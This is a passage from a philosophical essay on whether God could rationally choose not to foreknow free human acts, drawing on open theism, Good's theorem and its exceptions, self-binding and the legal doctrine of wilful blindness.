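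Boyd also appeals to groups, as the Witnesses do. ReKnew's *Dealing With Objections to Open Theism, Part II* (2014) compares God's forecasts to those of insurers and advertisers, and suggests that God could foreknow that Jesus would be crucified without foreknowing exactly who would carry it out. An appeal to groups can't help with Peter, whom Jesus addressed in person, and it has a limit even for groups. If God infallibly knows that at least one of ten officials will take a bribe, and nine have refused, the tenth can no longer refuse. Insurers don't have this problem because their forecasts can be wrong. God can't infallibly know what a group will do and leave every member free, unless he can bring about the result without them.

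*An Actual-Sequence Theology* proposes that God knows some truths about free acts in an undetermined world, a position between full foreknowledge and Hasker's view. If the strength of God's evidence determines which truths he knows, as in Fischer's proposal about bootstrapping, nobody has to select them. But then God is ignorant of the others because his evidence about them is weaker, not because he chose to be.

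### What the remaining knowledge gives away

God has to know Peter's character to predict his actions from it, and a God who knows people that well can infer much of what he has declined to look at. Suppose Jones is a planning official who has taken 95 of the 100 bribes developers have offered him. Somebody will offer him another on Saturday, and God declines to look at whether he takes it.

If Saturday's offer is much like the others, the odds that Jones will accept are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. God also knows that Jones has just put down a deposit on a boat that he can't afford on his salary. Suppose he is ten times as likely to have done this if he is going to accept as if he is going to refuse. By Bayes' rule, God should multiply the odds by ten, which gives 190 to 1, or a probability of about 99.5 per cent. Another independent fact of the same strength would bring the odds to 1,900 to 1,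 still without God having looked at Saturday.

Ignoring the boat would only bring the odds back to 19 to 1. To be really unsure, God would have to do without the record of earlier bribes and anything from which he could reconstruct it, including Jones's bank statements and the memories of Jones and the developers. Similarly, an AI system can sometimes reconstruct information that its makers have removed.

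All of these are facts about the past and present. Swinburne's God knows all such facts, which is why Swinburne thinks that God can predict people so accurately. A God who declines only to look at Saturday knows these facts too, so he can predict Jones just as accurately. For Jones to be less predictable, God would have to be ignorant of what Jones has already done, like the God who goes to find out what is happening in Sodom. But then he could hardly judge Jones fairly, or help the people whom Jones's decisions have harmed.

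God also faces the selection problem here. He can learn from other officials that an expensive boat is a telling sign, without knowing what Jones will do. But he can't go through Jones's purchases one at a time and discard the telling ones, because by then he has seen them. He has to rule out a class in advance, such as everything Jones buys, and most of what he gives up will be irrelevant purchases like groceries.

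Sometimes God could give up less knowledge. On Boyd's account, Peter was brave with Jesus beside him and cowardly without him. Somebody who knew this about Peter, but didn't know that the authorities would arrest Jesus, couldn't have predicted whether Peter would be brave or cowardly that night. Predicting his behavior required knowing both his character and his circumstances, so it would have been enough for God not to know one of them. Jones is a harder case because he takes bribes from nearly everyone, so somebody who knew his character could usually predict his choice without knowing who would offer the bribe.

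Knowing an outcome can also tell God which choices led to it. Watson observes that empires rise and fall through people's virtues and vices, and concludes that God must have seen all the choices involved in order to foretell the result. That conclusion is too strong, because you can know that a beginner will lose to a chess champion without knowing any of the moves. But the more detailed a prophecy is, the fewer ways it can come true. If God foretells that gates will be open, for example, God also knows that somebody will fail to shut them.

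### Whether near-certainty defeats the purpose

If God wanted only to leave Jones free, God could still be 99.5 per cent sure of what Jones will do. Watson quotes Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the early eighteenth century, who thought that God's foreknowledge differs from ours in degree. One person can often tell what another will do. A wiser person who knows them well can tell more reliably, and an angel more reliably still. Clarke thinks it reasonable to suppose that God, being so much more perfect, knows free acts with a certainty that none of the others can have. But Pike's argument applies only to a predictor who can't be wrong, so neither the angel nor a God who is only 99.5 per cent sure threatens Jones's freedom to refuse the bribe.

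Near-certainty is a bigger problem for the Witnesses' argument about sincerity. Suppose God promises Jones a reward for refusing Saturday's bribe, knowing there is one chance in 191 that Jones will refuse. If it would be hypocritical to make this promise while knowing that Jones will accept the bribe, it is hard to see how so small a chance makes it sincere. The Witnesses could answer that even a small chance gives God something to hope for, which is true but much less than they wanted. Boyd takes up a related objection to open theism, that even if God did not foreknow an evil deed from eternity, this doesn't explain why God failed to prevent it once it was highly probable.

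God could be nearly certain about each individual act and still be very uncertain about history. If each of eight billion people faces one choice a day that God can predict at odds of 190 to 1, about 42 million of them will do the less likely thing each day. If their choices are independent, God could forecast that total quite accurately without knowing which people it would include. Each surprise also changes the choices that other people face afterwards, so God's forecasts for the next century would be much worse than his forecasts for tomorrow. God could therefore leave history open, if he wanted to, while knowing everyone's character intimately. This would do little for Jones if he wants nobody to know on Friday what he will probably do on Saturday.

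## When it is rational to refuse free information

A God who has chosen not to know what will happen next week can't warn Hunt's underground church leader about the arrest. Refusing knowledge usually has drawbacks like this, even when the knowledge is free. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent can expect to do at least as well by getting free information before a decision as by deciding without it. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow put the theorem as advice, "look before you leap if looking is free". Looking is free only if it takes no money or time and rules out no other opportunity. The theorem has exceptions, and anyone who thinks chosen ignorance can be rational needs one that applies to the agent they have in mind.

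### Relief for one of two towns

Suppose an earthquake has struck either town A or town B, and an official can send only one relief convoy. She thinks the probability that A needs it is 0.6. Sending it to the right town is worth 100, and sending it to the wrong one is worth nothing. If she decides at once, she will choose A, with an expected value of 60.

Suppose she can first check a free satellite signal that identifies the right town 80 per cent of the time, whichever town that is. The probability that A needs help and the signal points to A is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The probability that B needs help and the signal points to B is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Whichever way the signal points, it is more likely to be right than wrong, so she follows it. Her chance of sending the convoy to the right town is then 0.48 + 0.32, or 0.8, which makes her decision worth 80. A signal that was never wrong would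 make it worth 100.

Checking the signal can still turn out badly. There is a 0.12 chance that A needs help and the signal points to B, in which case she would have done better not to look. But there is a 0.32 chance that looking saves her from a mistake. A signal that was right only 55 per cent of the time would not affect her choice. Even if it pointed to B, A would still be more likely to need help, so she would choose A and expect 60, as before.

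To prove the theorem in general, let P(e) be the probability that looking gives result e, and let V(a | e) be the expected value of option a given that result.

- Deciding now is worth the highest value that any single option a gives to the sum of P(e) × V(a | e) over all results.
- Looking first is worth the sum of P(e) × the highest V(a | e) for each result.

Someone who decides now has to take the same option whatever the result would have been. Someone who looks first can still take that option after every result, and will switch only if another option has a higher expected value, so looking first can't be worth less. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing between tax regimes. If it can choose the best regime for each state separately, the total can't be lower than under a single national regime, since it could still choose the same one everywhere.

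The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
- The agent updates by conditionalization, which means adopting as its new probabilities the old ones conditional on what it has learned, and it is certain beforehand that it will do so.
- The possible results exclude each other and cover every case, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.
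- Looking makes no other difference. It doesn't affect the facts that the decision depends on, or how good each outcome would be.

When all four hold, one can calculate how much expected value an agent loses by refusing to look. Suppose something worth 100 depends on preparing for the right outcome. The God who gives odds of 190 to 1 that Jones will accept Saturday's bribe can expect about 99.5 without looking, so looking would add only about half a point. If God had also given up the evidence about Jones's past and thought the two outcomes equally likely, looking would add 50. God loses little by refusing to look when already nearly certain, but the refusal then leaves very little unknown.

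### When part of an answer is worse than none

Many of the exceptions to Good's theorem involve information that is incomplete or unreliable. Ahmed and Salow borrow one from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions. At a glance you can tell where the hand is only to within one position. Before looking, you could pay 60 cents to bet on whether the position is odd or even, and receive a dollar if you are right.

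If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. If it is at 52, you bet on odd and also lose. You would therefore do better not to look. On Ahmed and Salow's account, you can't correct for this by always betting the other way, because you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance has left open and so don't know which way to correct. Good's proof doesn't apply because the things you might learn overlap.

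In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth drops the assumption that agents are certain how they will update their beliefs. Rationality can then require them to refuse free and relevant information. For example, if you think a report might lead you to the wrong conclusion, you may have good reason not to read it.

Attitudes to risk provide another exception. In a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and you make two separate choices:

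| Choice | Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| First | Play safe | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second | Gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second | Play safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people gamble in the first choice and play safe in the second, where they can be sure of a million. Suppose you can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, your decision makes no difference. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so in at least one of them you will be willing to take the option you initially rejected. In that choice, finding out can only move you away from the option you now prefer.

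This pattern of preferences breaks the rules of expected utility, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to care about risk in this way. Critics reply that a bookmaker could charge someone with these preferences a dollar for *not* telling them something. Ahmed and Salow say only that rationality doesn't obviously forbid such preferences.

People whose uncertainty is too vague for a single probability can also have reason to refuse information. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed such cases in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that someone who represents uncertainty by a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose bias you know nothing about. You are happy to pay 40 cents for a bet that pays a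 dollar if the fair coin landed heads. Then you learn that the two coins landed the same way. The fair coin is now heads exactly if the other one is, and you have no idea how likely that is. If you judge a bet by the worst probability you can't rule out, you will now refuse this one. You would also have refused it if you had learned that the coins landed differently, so you would turn down a good bet whichever answer you got.

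In all these cases, a complete and reliable answer would have been harmless. If you could see the number itself in Allais's puzzle, you could take the better option for that number, and you would never do worse than if you had always gambled or always played safe. Even a very cautious person should welcome that. The same is true if you can read the clock exactly or see how the fair coin landed. An infallible look at whether Jones will take the bribe would also be a complete answer, at least for decisions that depend on nothing else God doesn't know. So these exceptions give God little reason not to look. They could apply to a superintelligent AI, because it would still have imperfect instruments and might make mistakes in reasoning.

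Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle than Good's, which is to make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. This doesn't always require learning the answer. The official could connect the satellite signal to a machine that directs the convoy without telling her where it is going, and her decision would still be worth 80. An agent can therefore sometimes benefit from information while remaining ignorant of it, as long as something else can hold the information. God has nothing else to hold it, just as God has no assistant to remove the names from manuscripts.

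### Complete answers one might still refuse

People with weak wills can have reason to avoid even a complete answer. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies someone whose preferences change over time and who is deciding how much to consume of something that may do harm later. The person can freely learn how harmful it is, but may stop learning before finding out.

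For example, suppose an evening drink gives you 5 units of pleasure and does either 6 or 18 units of harm the next day, with equal probability. In the morning you give the pleasure and the harm their full weight, but by the evening you give tomorrow's harm only half. If you don't know which harm to expect, the average is 12, which feels like 6 in the evening, so you don't drink. If you learned that the harm was only 6, it would feel like 3 and you would drink, although in the morning you would have thought it a mistake. If you learned that it was 18, you would abstain, as you would have done anyway. So in the morning you would rather not find out. In the cases Carrillo and Mariotti describe, the person is better off at every stage with this ignorance than with complete learning.

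A perfect being doesn't need ignorance to control itself. A superintelligent AI might if its preferences changed over time, but it would probably do better to restrict its later choices directly.

A person can rationally avoid spoilers without being weak-willed. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an example from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele in which you would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you enjoy the suspense. Reading a plot summary first would ruin the novel, and you would then choose the biography. A reader of Schwarz's blog suggests treating the spoiled and unspoiled novels as different options. But however one describes the case, reading the summary changes how good an outcome would be, so Good's theorem doesn't apply.

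This exception could apply to God, who might enjoy being surprised by people or might think that foreseeing their choices would violate their privacy. But it makes ignorance rational only for an agent that values ignorance more than the benefits of the information. A reader may well value suspense more than a better-informed choice of book, but it is hard to believe that a good God could value it more than warning the church leader. God would therefore need a weightier reason than enjoyment.

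Schwarz also gives examples in which someone predicts what you will do. In Newcomb's problem, you may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she foresaw that you would take only that one, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. According to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, you should take only the opaque box. Now suppose you may look inside it first. Whatever you see, taking both boxes will get you $1,000 more, so you will take both. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So if you accept evidential decision theory, you should refuse to look.

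Causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects, has its own cases in which you should refuse free information. In one of them, a reliable predictor has guessed whether you will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in a black box. If not, she put $2 in a white one. You may take only one box, and you think both guesses equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which you now value at $1. If you do look, you will conclude that she expected it and take the black box, which you now value at only 50 cents. So you should leave the curtains closed, although the weather has nothing to do with the money. You don't have to be a causal decision theorist to agree, because people who look usually leave with $1, while those who keep the curtains closed usually leave with $2.

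These examples require somebody who can predict the agent. Nobody can predict God, but copies of a superintelligent AI, or an equally capable rival, could predict that AI.

### A governor who always comes to the rescue

Other people can also react to what an agent knows. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to receive a message can be an advantage, since there is no point in threatening someone who won't hear the threat. Knowing the future can similarly be a disadvantage if it leads people to rely on the agent to foresee their troubles.

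Suppose a governor watches a person attempt something difficult. Making an effort lowers the person's payoff by 3 and cuts the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.1. Failure lowers each of their payoffs by 10. If the governor foresees that the person will fail without help, he can arrange a rescue, which lowers his own payoff by 8 and spares the person the whole loss from failure.

A governor who foresees a failure will prevent it, because losing 8 is better than losing 10. The person knows this and so has no reason to make an effort. The governor then has to carry out a rescue half the time, for an expected loss of 4.

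If the governor can't foresee failures, he won't arrange a rescue just in case, because that would cost more than he stands to lose. A person who knows this expects to lose 5 without effort, and 4 with it (3 for the effort and 1 for the remaining risk). So the person makes the effort, and the governor expects to lose only 1. But it is the person's *belief* about the governor that makes the difference:

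| The governor | The person believes that he | Effort? | Governor's expected loss | Person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees failures | Foresees them | No | 4 | 0 |
| Is blind to them | Is blind | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Is blind to them | Foresees them | No | 5 | 5 |
| Foresees failures | Is blind | Yes | 0.8 | 3 |

A governor who is secretly blind does worst, because the person relies on a rescue that won't come. Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic ignorance and information design*, likewise study agents who can commit *publicly* not to look at information meant for them. The governor does best by pretending to be blind, so the person has good reason to doubt him when he says he is, and proving it is a separate problem.

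A promise not to rescue anyone would work as well as blindness if the person believed it. The governor would again expect to lose 1, and he would keep his knowledge. But each time he foresaw a failure, he could save 2 by breaking his word, so the promise is credible only if breaking it would make him lose more than 2. An ordinary governor might therefore prefer blindness, which removes the temptation. Swinburne's God always keeps promises, so this God could keep the foreknowledge and promise not to use it, provided people knew about the promise.

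The governor can foresee some failures without making effort pointless. If he foresees a fraction *f* of the coming failures, with no false alarms, the person expects to lose 4 − *f* with effort and 5 − 5*f* without it, so effort is worthwhile as long as *f* is less than a quarter. Even without infallible foreknowledge, a God who can predict people as well as Swinburne's can would foresee far more than a quarter of the failures.

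Not knowing helps this governor but hurts the person, who loses 4 instead of nothing, and their combined loss rises from 4 to 5. A ruler who cared only about his own losses would choose not to know, but a God who also cares about the person needs another reason. One such reason, which many religious people accept, is that people become better by making an effort and living with the results. If that is right, the example explains why God might want people not to count on being rescued, but a promise not to rescue them would achieve that as well as ignorance would.

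### Deciding what one already knows one will do

An official deciding where to send a convoy doesn't know where she will send it until she makes up her mind. An agent that foresaw everything would already know what it was going to choose, and some philosophers think it could then no longer decide. In *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, Hunt (1997) asks whether foreknowledge might be a good thing that one can have too much of.

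Richard Taylor, who invented the story of Osmo, argued in 1964 that we can't deliberate about what we already know we will do. He used a similar idea against determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. As *Taylor's Deliberation Argument* (Lee 2004) presents it, we can deliberate about what we will do, but we couldn't if it were possible to know beforehand what that would be. Determinism would make such knowledge possible, so the argument concludes that determinism is false. But even if someone could know what we will do, it doesn't follow that we know it ourselves while deliberating. For example, you can deliberate over a menu while your husband already knows that you will order the fish.

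A God with complete foreknowledge, however, does have the knowledge. Descartes thought that a being who always sees clearly what is good has no need to deliberate, so perhaps God loses little. But the American philosopher Tomis Kapitan argued that such a God couldn't even act intentionally. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, reconstructs the argument, which in outline is:

1. To act, an agent has to acquire an intention to do something at some time.
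2. Nobody can acquire an intention to do something without regarding it as still open whether they will do it.
3. Nobody can regard this as open if they already know whether they will do it.
4. So an agent who always knows everything it will do never acts.

Kapitan had already examined what deliberators take for granted in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986), which quotes Kant's view that a rational being must regard its own will as free. In a later passage that Hunt quotes, Kapitan asks what could motivate someone who knows the outcome. If it is going to happen, there is no need to act, and if it isn't, acting cannot succeed. Hunt compares this to an argument reportedly made during the bombing of London in 1940, that precautions are useless if a bomb will kill you and unnecessary if it won't. But if you will survive, that may be because you take precautions. In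 the same way, God might know that the church leader will escape as a result of God's warning.

Hunt rejects both the first step and the third. When he takes an umbrella on his way out, his action is intentional because it depends on his beliefs and desires, such as his belief that it is raining and his wish to stay dry. It doesn't matter when he formed the intention. God might always have had his intentions rather than acquired them.

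Hunt argues against the third step with a story by the philosopher Alvin Goldman about a man who finds a book of predictions that always come true. The last prediction is that he will kill himself in five years. He reluctantly believes it, but his life is going well and he has no intention of doing it. He comes to intend it only later, when his circumstances get much worse. So you can believe that you will do something before you intend to do it.

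The story shows that belief and intention are different, but the man doesn't yet know what will change his mind. A God who foresees everything also foresees every reason that will ever move him, so it is hard to see what he would be waiting for. Hunt's reply to the first step is therefore his better defence of God. Such a God can act on intentions he has always had, but it seems he can never form a new one.

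Kapitan replied in 1994 that God would also know his own *past* beliefs about what he was going to do, which would make those acts look unavoidable to him. Hunt (1996), in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, calls this a considerable advance on the original argument, but points out that it is the old problem of foreknowledge and freedom. It is Pike's argument applied to God's acts instead of a human's, so anyone with an answer to Pike can use it here. On Swinburne's account, God doesn't foreknow his own free acts, but, as Fouts saw, he doesn't choose this ignorance.

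Even if God can know his own future acts, he has to be careful how he uses the knowledge. Suppose the official foresees that she will send the convoy to B. She knows that she never makes mistakes, so she concludes that B must be the town in need and sends the convoy there. Her only reason for believing that B needs help is that she will choose it, and her only reason for choosing it is that belief, so she has acted without learning anything about either town.

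The American philosopher Isaac Levi thought that nobody should try to predict their own choice while making it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he argues that someone choosing between options has to regard each as a serious possibility. He also defends the stronger claim that they shouldn't assign probabilities to their options at all.

Levi argues from bets. Suppose the official has no signal to consult and prefers sending the convoy to A. You offer her a bet that pays $1 if she sends it there. She would pay any price up to a dollar, because she can buy the bet and then send the convoy to A. If the price she will pay measures how probable she thinks it is that she will choose A, she must be certain that she will. By the weaker claim, sending the convoy to B is then no longer one of her options. The same reasoning removes every option except the best ones, so principles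 of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that she should have a probability for her own choice.

Rabinowicz challenges this view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* According to Levi, Rabinowicz objects that an agent who has any doubt about whether she will choose A may be wary of paying a high price for a bet that she will. Levi answers that she controls whether she wins, so there is no room for doubt. Levi seems right about what she would pay, but this may only show that bets are a poor measure of people's beliefs about things they control, since they can make sure of winning. Levi says that the argument depends on equating the price with a probability. Without that assumption, he thinks she could consistently have probabilities for her own choices, but they would be useless to her in deciding.

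In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that it is ordinary to assign probabilities to your own choices while you are still deliberating. When choosing between red and white wine, you can judge that you are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than to drink a shot of petrol. If one of two universities you are choosing between raises its offer by $10,000, you will naturally think it more likely that you will go there, even before you have decided. Hájek also notes that you may have had a probability for your choice last week. If it disappears when you start deliberating, you have lost it without learning anything that counts against it.

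These examples are convincing against Levi's stronger claim, but they don't refute the weaker one. They also don't help a God who foresees his own choices, because he would be certain of them. Hunt would reply to the weaker claim that knowing you *won't* do something is different from being *unable* to do it. The official can know that she won't send the convoy to B and still be able to send it there.

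Rabinowicz suggests that Levi's side could make its view more plausible by supposing that one part of the mind might predict what we will do while another part chooses without access to the prediction. This resembles Loke's account of Jesus's knowledge, and an engineer could perhaps build an AI system that way. The division would let an agent deliberate without losing its forecast, but only the part that chooses would be ignorant.

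If God must be ignorant of his own choices to make them, he must also be ignorant of much else. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Levi's stronger view, he then can't have a probability for whether she will worry. Similarly, if the church leader will escape only if God warns him, a God who foresees the escape with certainty also knows that he will give the warning. So a God who wants to leave his own decisions open has a reason not to look at anything they will affect, whether or not foreknowledge threatens anyone else's freedom. God can still know that the authorities will arrest the leader if nobody warns him, because this leaves open whether God will warn him.

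## Keeping the choice and answering for what it hides

God may have a good reason on Monday not to look at what Jones will do on Saturday, but that reason may be weaker by Thursday. Suppose Jones quarrels with a developer on Wednesday and buys a can of petrol on the way home. The petrol may only be for his mower, but if God cares about the developer, he now has a reason to look that he didn't have before. Because he can look whenever he likes, he has to decide again whether to do so.

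### Deciding again each day

Suppose that a fire at the developer's house would do 100 units of harm, that looking would let God prevent it, and that not looking is worth 2 units to God. On Monday he thinks the chance of a fire is one in a thousand. Looking would prevent an expected 0.1 units of harm, so he is right not to look. On Wednesday the chance rises to one in twenty. Looking would now prevent an expected 5 units, so he should look. He should look as soon as the chance goes above 2 per cent.

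People often break resolutions because their preferences change. God's preferences stay the same, but he looks at the future because the evidence has changed. Having constant preferences therefore doesn't help him stay ignorant.

The example assumes that looking would help. God can't prevent what he has already foreseen, so he has a reason to look for a warning, such as Jones setting off with the petrol on Friday night, but not to look at the fire itself.

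God must also never lapse. Someone who gives up using a power can use it once and then go back to not using it, but a single look at Saturday gives God the foreknowledge that Pike's argument requires. Suppose that each day there is an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that God gets a strong enough reason to look. His ignorance of an event five days away then has a 99.5 per cent chance of lasting until it happens, but for an event ten years away the chance is less than 3 per cent.

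A believer could say that no harm would ever be a strong enough reason. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, J. L. Mackie (1955) argues that evil is inconsistent with a God who is both omnipotent and wholly good, and he considers a similar answer about power. He asks why God doesn't leave people free to will rightly but step in when he sees them beginning to will wrongly. If God could do this and doesn't, Mackie thinks, the value of the freedom in a wrong choice must outweigh its wrongness, which isn't how theists usually talk about sin. He concludes that theists can blame evil on human freedom only if God has made people so free that he *can't* control them.

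Another possible explanation is that God refuses to look at Jones because of what would become of people if he always looked. Similarly, a parent who steps in before every mistake leaves a child no chance to grow up, although stepping in once would do no harm. But this explains only why God doesn't look often. It doesn't explain why he wouldn't look when the harm would be serious, since a parent who lets a child make mistakes will still stop the child from running into the road.

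### Whether God could make himself unable to look

God can be sure of never looking only if he gives up the power to look. As long as he keeps that power, he can end his ignorance whenever he likes, as Swinburne's God can by withdrawing free will. Salt suggests that a God who had chosen to give up foreknowledge could restore it if his battle against Satan were going badly.

Mackie asks whether an omnipotent being could make things that it can't later control, or make rules that bind it. If it could, and did, it would no longer be omnipotent, because there would be things it couldn't do. If it couldn't, there is already something it can't do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the general form of the old question of whether God could create a stone too heavy for God to lift.

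Mackie finds the same puzzle in politics, in whether the British parliament could pass a law that forbids any future parliament to nationalise the banks and also forbids its own repeal. He solves it by distinguishing first-order omnipotence, which is unlimited power to act, from second-order omnipotence, which is unlimited power to decide what powers things will have. God could have first-order omnipotence at every moment, but then nothing could ever act independently of him. Or God could once have had second-order omnipotence and used it to give other things independent powers, after which he would no longer have first-order omnipotence. No being that lasts through time can have the second kind and also be certain of always having the first, since it could use the second to destroy the first.

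The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart draws a similar distinction in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). A God with *continuing* omnipotence has the same powers at every moment, so he can't reduce them. A God with *self-embracing* omnipotence can destroy his own omnipotence for the future, but only once. Hart thinks the kind of power a parliament has depends on which rule people in its legal system accept, not on logic. In Britain, they accept that Parliament can't protect its laws from repeal.

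Applying this to knowledge gives us two different Gods. The continuing God can always find out whatever there is to find out. He can go without looking for as long as he likes, but he can't give up the ability to look. The self-embracing God could destroy his own power to see free acts beforehand, and would then no longer have a daily choice about whether to look. Adam Clarke defined omniscience as the power to know all things. By that definition, the continuing God would remain omniscient however little he looked at, but the self-embracing God would stop being omniscient once he destroyed that power.

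In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, part of a 1990 book about constitutions that allow their own amendment, Suber denies that these distinctions remove the contradiction. He counts a new rule as inconsistent with an old one if it forbids what the old one permitted. A power that irrevocably limits itself makes a rule of this kind, and Suber says that authorising an inconsistency doesn't get rid of it. He is right about that, but his test for inconsistency seems too strict, because "God can look" and "God can't look" conflict only if they are about the same time. If a man sells his car on Tuesday, he can't drive it on Wednesday, but this doesn't contradict his being able to drive it on Monday.

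Suber's better objection to permanent limits on governments is that a later generation can stop accepting whatever an earlier one declared unchangeable. He says this doesn't apply in the same way to deities. So a government that destroys its forecasts and forbids new ones can't make itself permanently ignorant, even if a God could.

It isn't clear that having the power to blind himself would make God any better. Mawson, in *Divine Eternity*, argues that we should attribute to an omnipotent being whichever abilities make it most powerful, and he thinks it is better to be able to lift any stone than to be able to make one too heavy to lift. By the same reasoning, it seems better to be able to look at anything than to be able to make oneself blind. A God who keeps the power to look can do everything that the blind God does, and can do better when looking is worthwhile. Giving up the power is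 better only if a guarantee that he will never look is itself valuable, for instance because people need to be certain of it.

Blinding himself also wouldn't free God from responsibility. Nobody could blame him on Wednesday for failing to look, because he would be unable to. But he would have to answer for blinding himself when he knew that people sometimes burn down houses.

### Ulysses and his crew

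The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made Homer's Ulysses the standard example of someone who binds himself. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) discusses how Ulysses prepares to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. For Elster, binding oneself requires setting something up in the outside world, as Ulysses does with the ropes and the crew, so a private resolution doesn't count.

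Ulysses keeps the knowledge and gives up the power to act on it. His crew do without the knowledge, and because they can't hear the song, they can safely keep their hands free. If Ulysses hadn't wanted to hear the Sirens, he could have used wax too and wouldn't have needed the ropes.

A God with continuing omnipotence can't do what Ulysses did, because he can break any rope and overrule any crew. A governor could do it by handing his forecasts to a court and arranging that he may read them only with its consent. Hart discusses a similar law, in which Parliament would fix a minimum wage for engineers and provide that no later bill about their pay will take effect unless the Engineers' Union agrees, and that Parliament can repeal this provision only in the same way. Later laws could still change the wage, but Parliament could no longer change it by itself. Hart thinks British law gave no clear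 answer about whether such an arrangement would be valid.

This is an attractive middle course for a governor. He can still end his ignorance, but only if a court that doesn't share his temptations decides that a danger is serious enough. The arrangement works only if the court is strong enough to refuse him. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves, and a governor might likewise be more eager to impose ignorance on his successors than on himself.

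God could promise Jones not to look without Jones's consent. Falls-Corbitt and McLain had something close to this in mind when they described God as listening only when asked. If God always keeps promises, a promise may bind God as well as a rope would. But Mawson points out a danger in such promises. Mawson compares God's promise after the flood never to do anything similar again to a policeman's promise never to arrest a certain man. The policeman then has to hope that the man behaves himself, because if the man doesn't, the policeman must either break his word or do less than he ought.

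A God who had promised Jones not to look would be in the same position on Wednesday. He could have avoided it by allowing exceptions, but then he would have had to decide whether buying petrol after a quarrel was one.

### Closing one's eyes

Suppose Jones burns the house down and God never looked ahead to see whether he would. Salt imagines telling a neighbour that he is going to kill a man called Jim. The neighbour forgets the conversation as soon as he goes indoors, and Jim is killed. Salt thinks the neighbour bears some responsibility, although he took no part in the killing. But the neighbour forgot by accident, so a God who chose to forget would be more to blame. A God who had never looked would be more like a neighbour who finds a letter from the killer on his doormat and doesn't open it. How wrong it is to leave the letter unopened depends partly on what he thinks is in it.

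English and American courts call deliberate ignorance wilful blindness. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to think a person may close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead ignorance. The leading modern case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), available in full on FindLaw.

SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one of these fryers in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no American patent markings. It copied everything but the cosmetic features for an American customer. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him whose fryer it had copied. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

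The US Supreme Court agreed that the law required knowledge, but held by eight votes to one that wilful blindness was enough. It set two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Wilful blindness requires more than recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the Supreme Court thought this test too weak on both points. Pentalpha still lost. The Court could think of no reason for its chief executive to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*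 (2011) notes that the Court had never before let proof of wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and that the standard might extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

A God who gives odds of 190 to 1 that Jones will take a bribe meets the first requirement, but one who thinks there is one chance in twenty of a fire doesn't, and is at most reckless. Whether God meets the second requirement depends on how he stays ignorant. In the Jehovah's Witnesses' comparison with a radio, God leaves the radio off, which is hardly a deliberate action to avoid learning something. The Or HaChaim's God, who shuts people's sins out of his mind, is closer to Pentalpha. A God who destroyed his own power to look would have taken the most drastic action, but he might have done it before there was any Jones to suspect.

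These results don't fit God very well. The second requirement makes sense for human beings, who can't investigate everything and shouldn't be punished for every question they failed to ask. But if God can look without effort, it is hard to see why leaving the radio off should be much better than switching it off.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, said that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that a person's reasons for staying blind may affect how blameworthy it is. He asked whether a defence lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying to the court is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. The first lawyer may have a respectable reason, since even guilty defendants need someone to argue their case.

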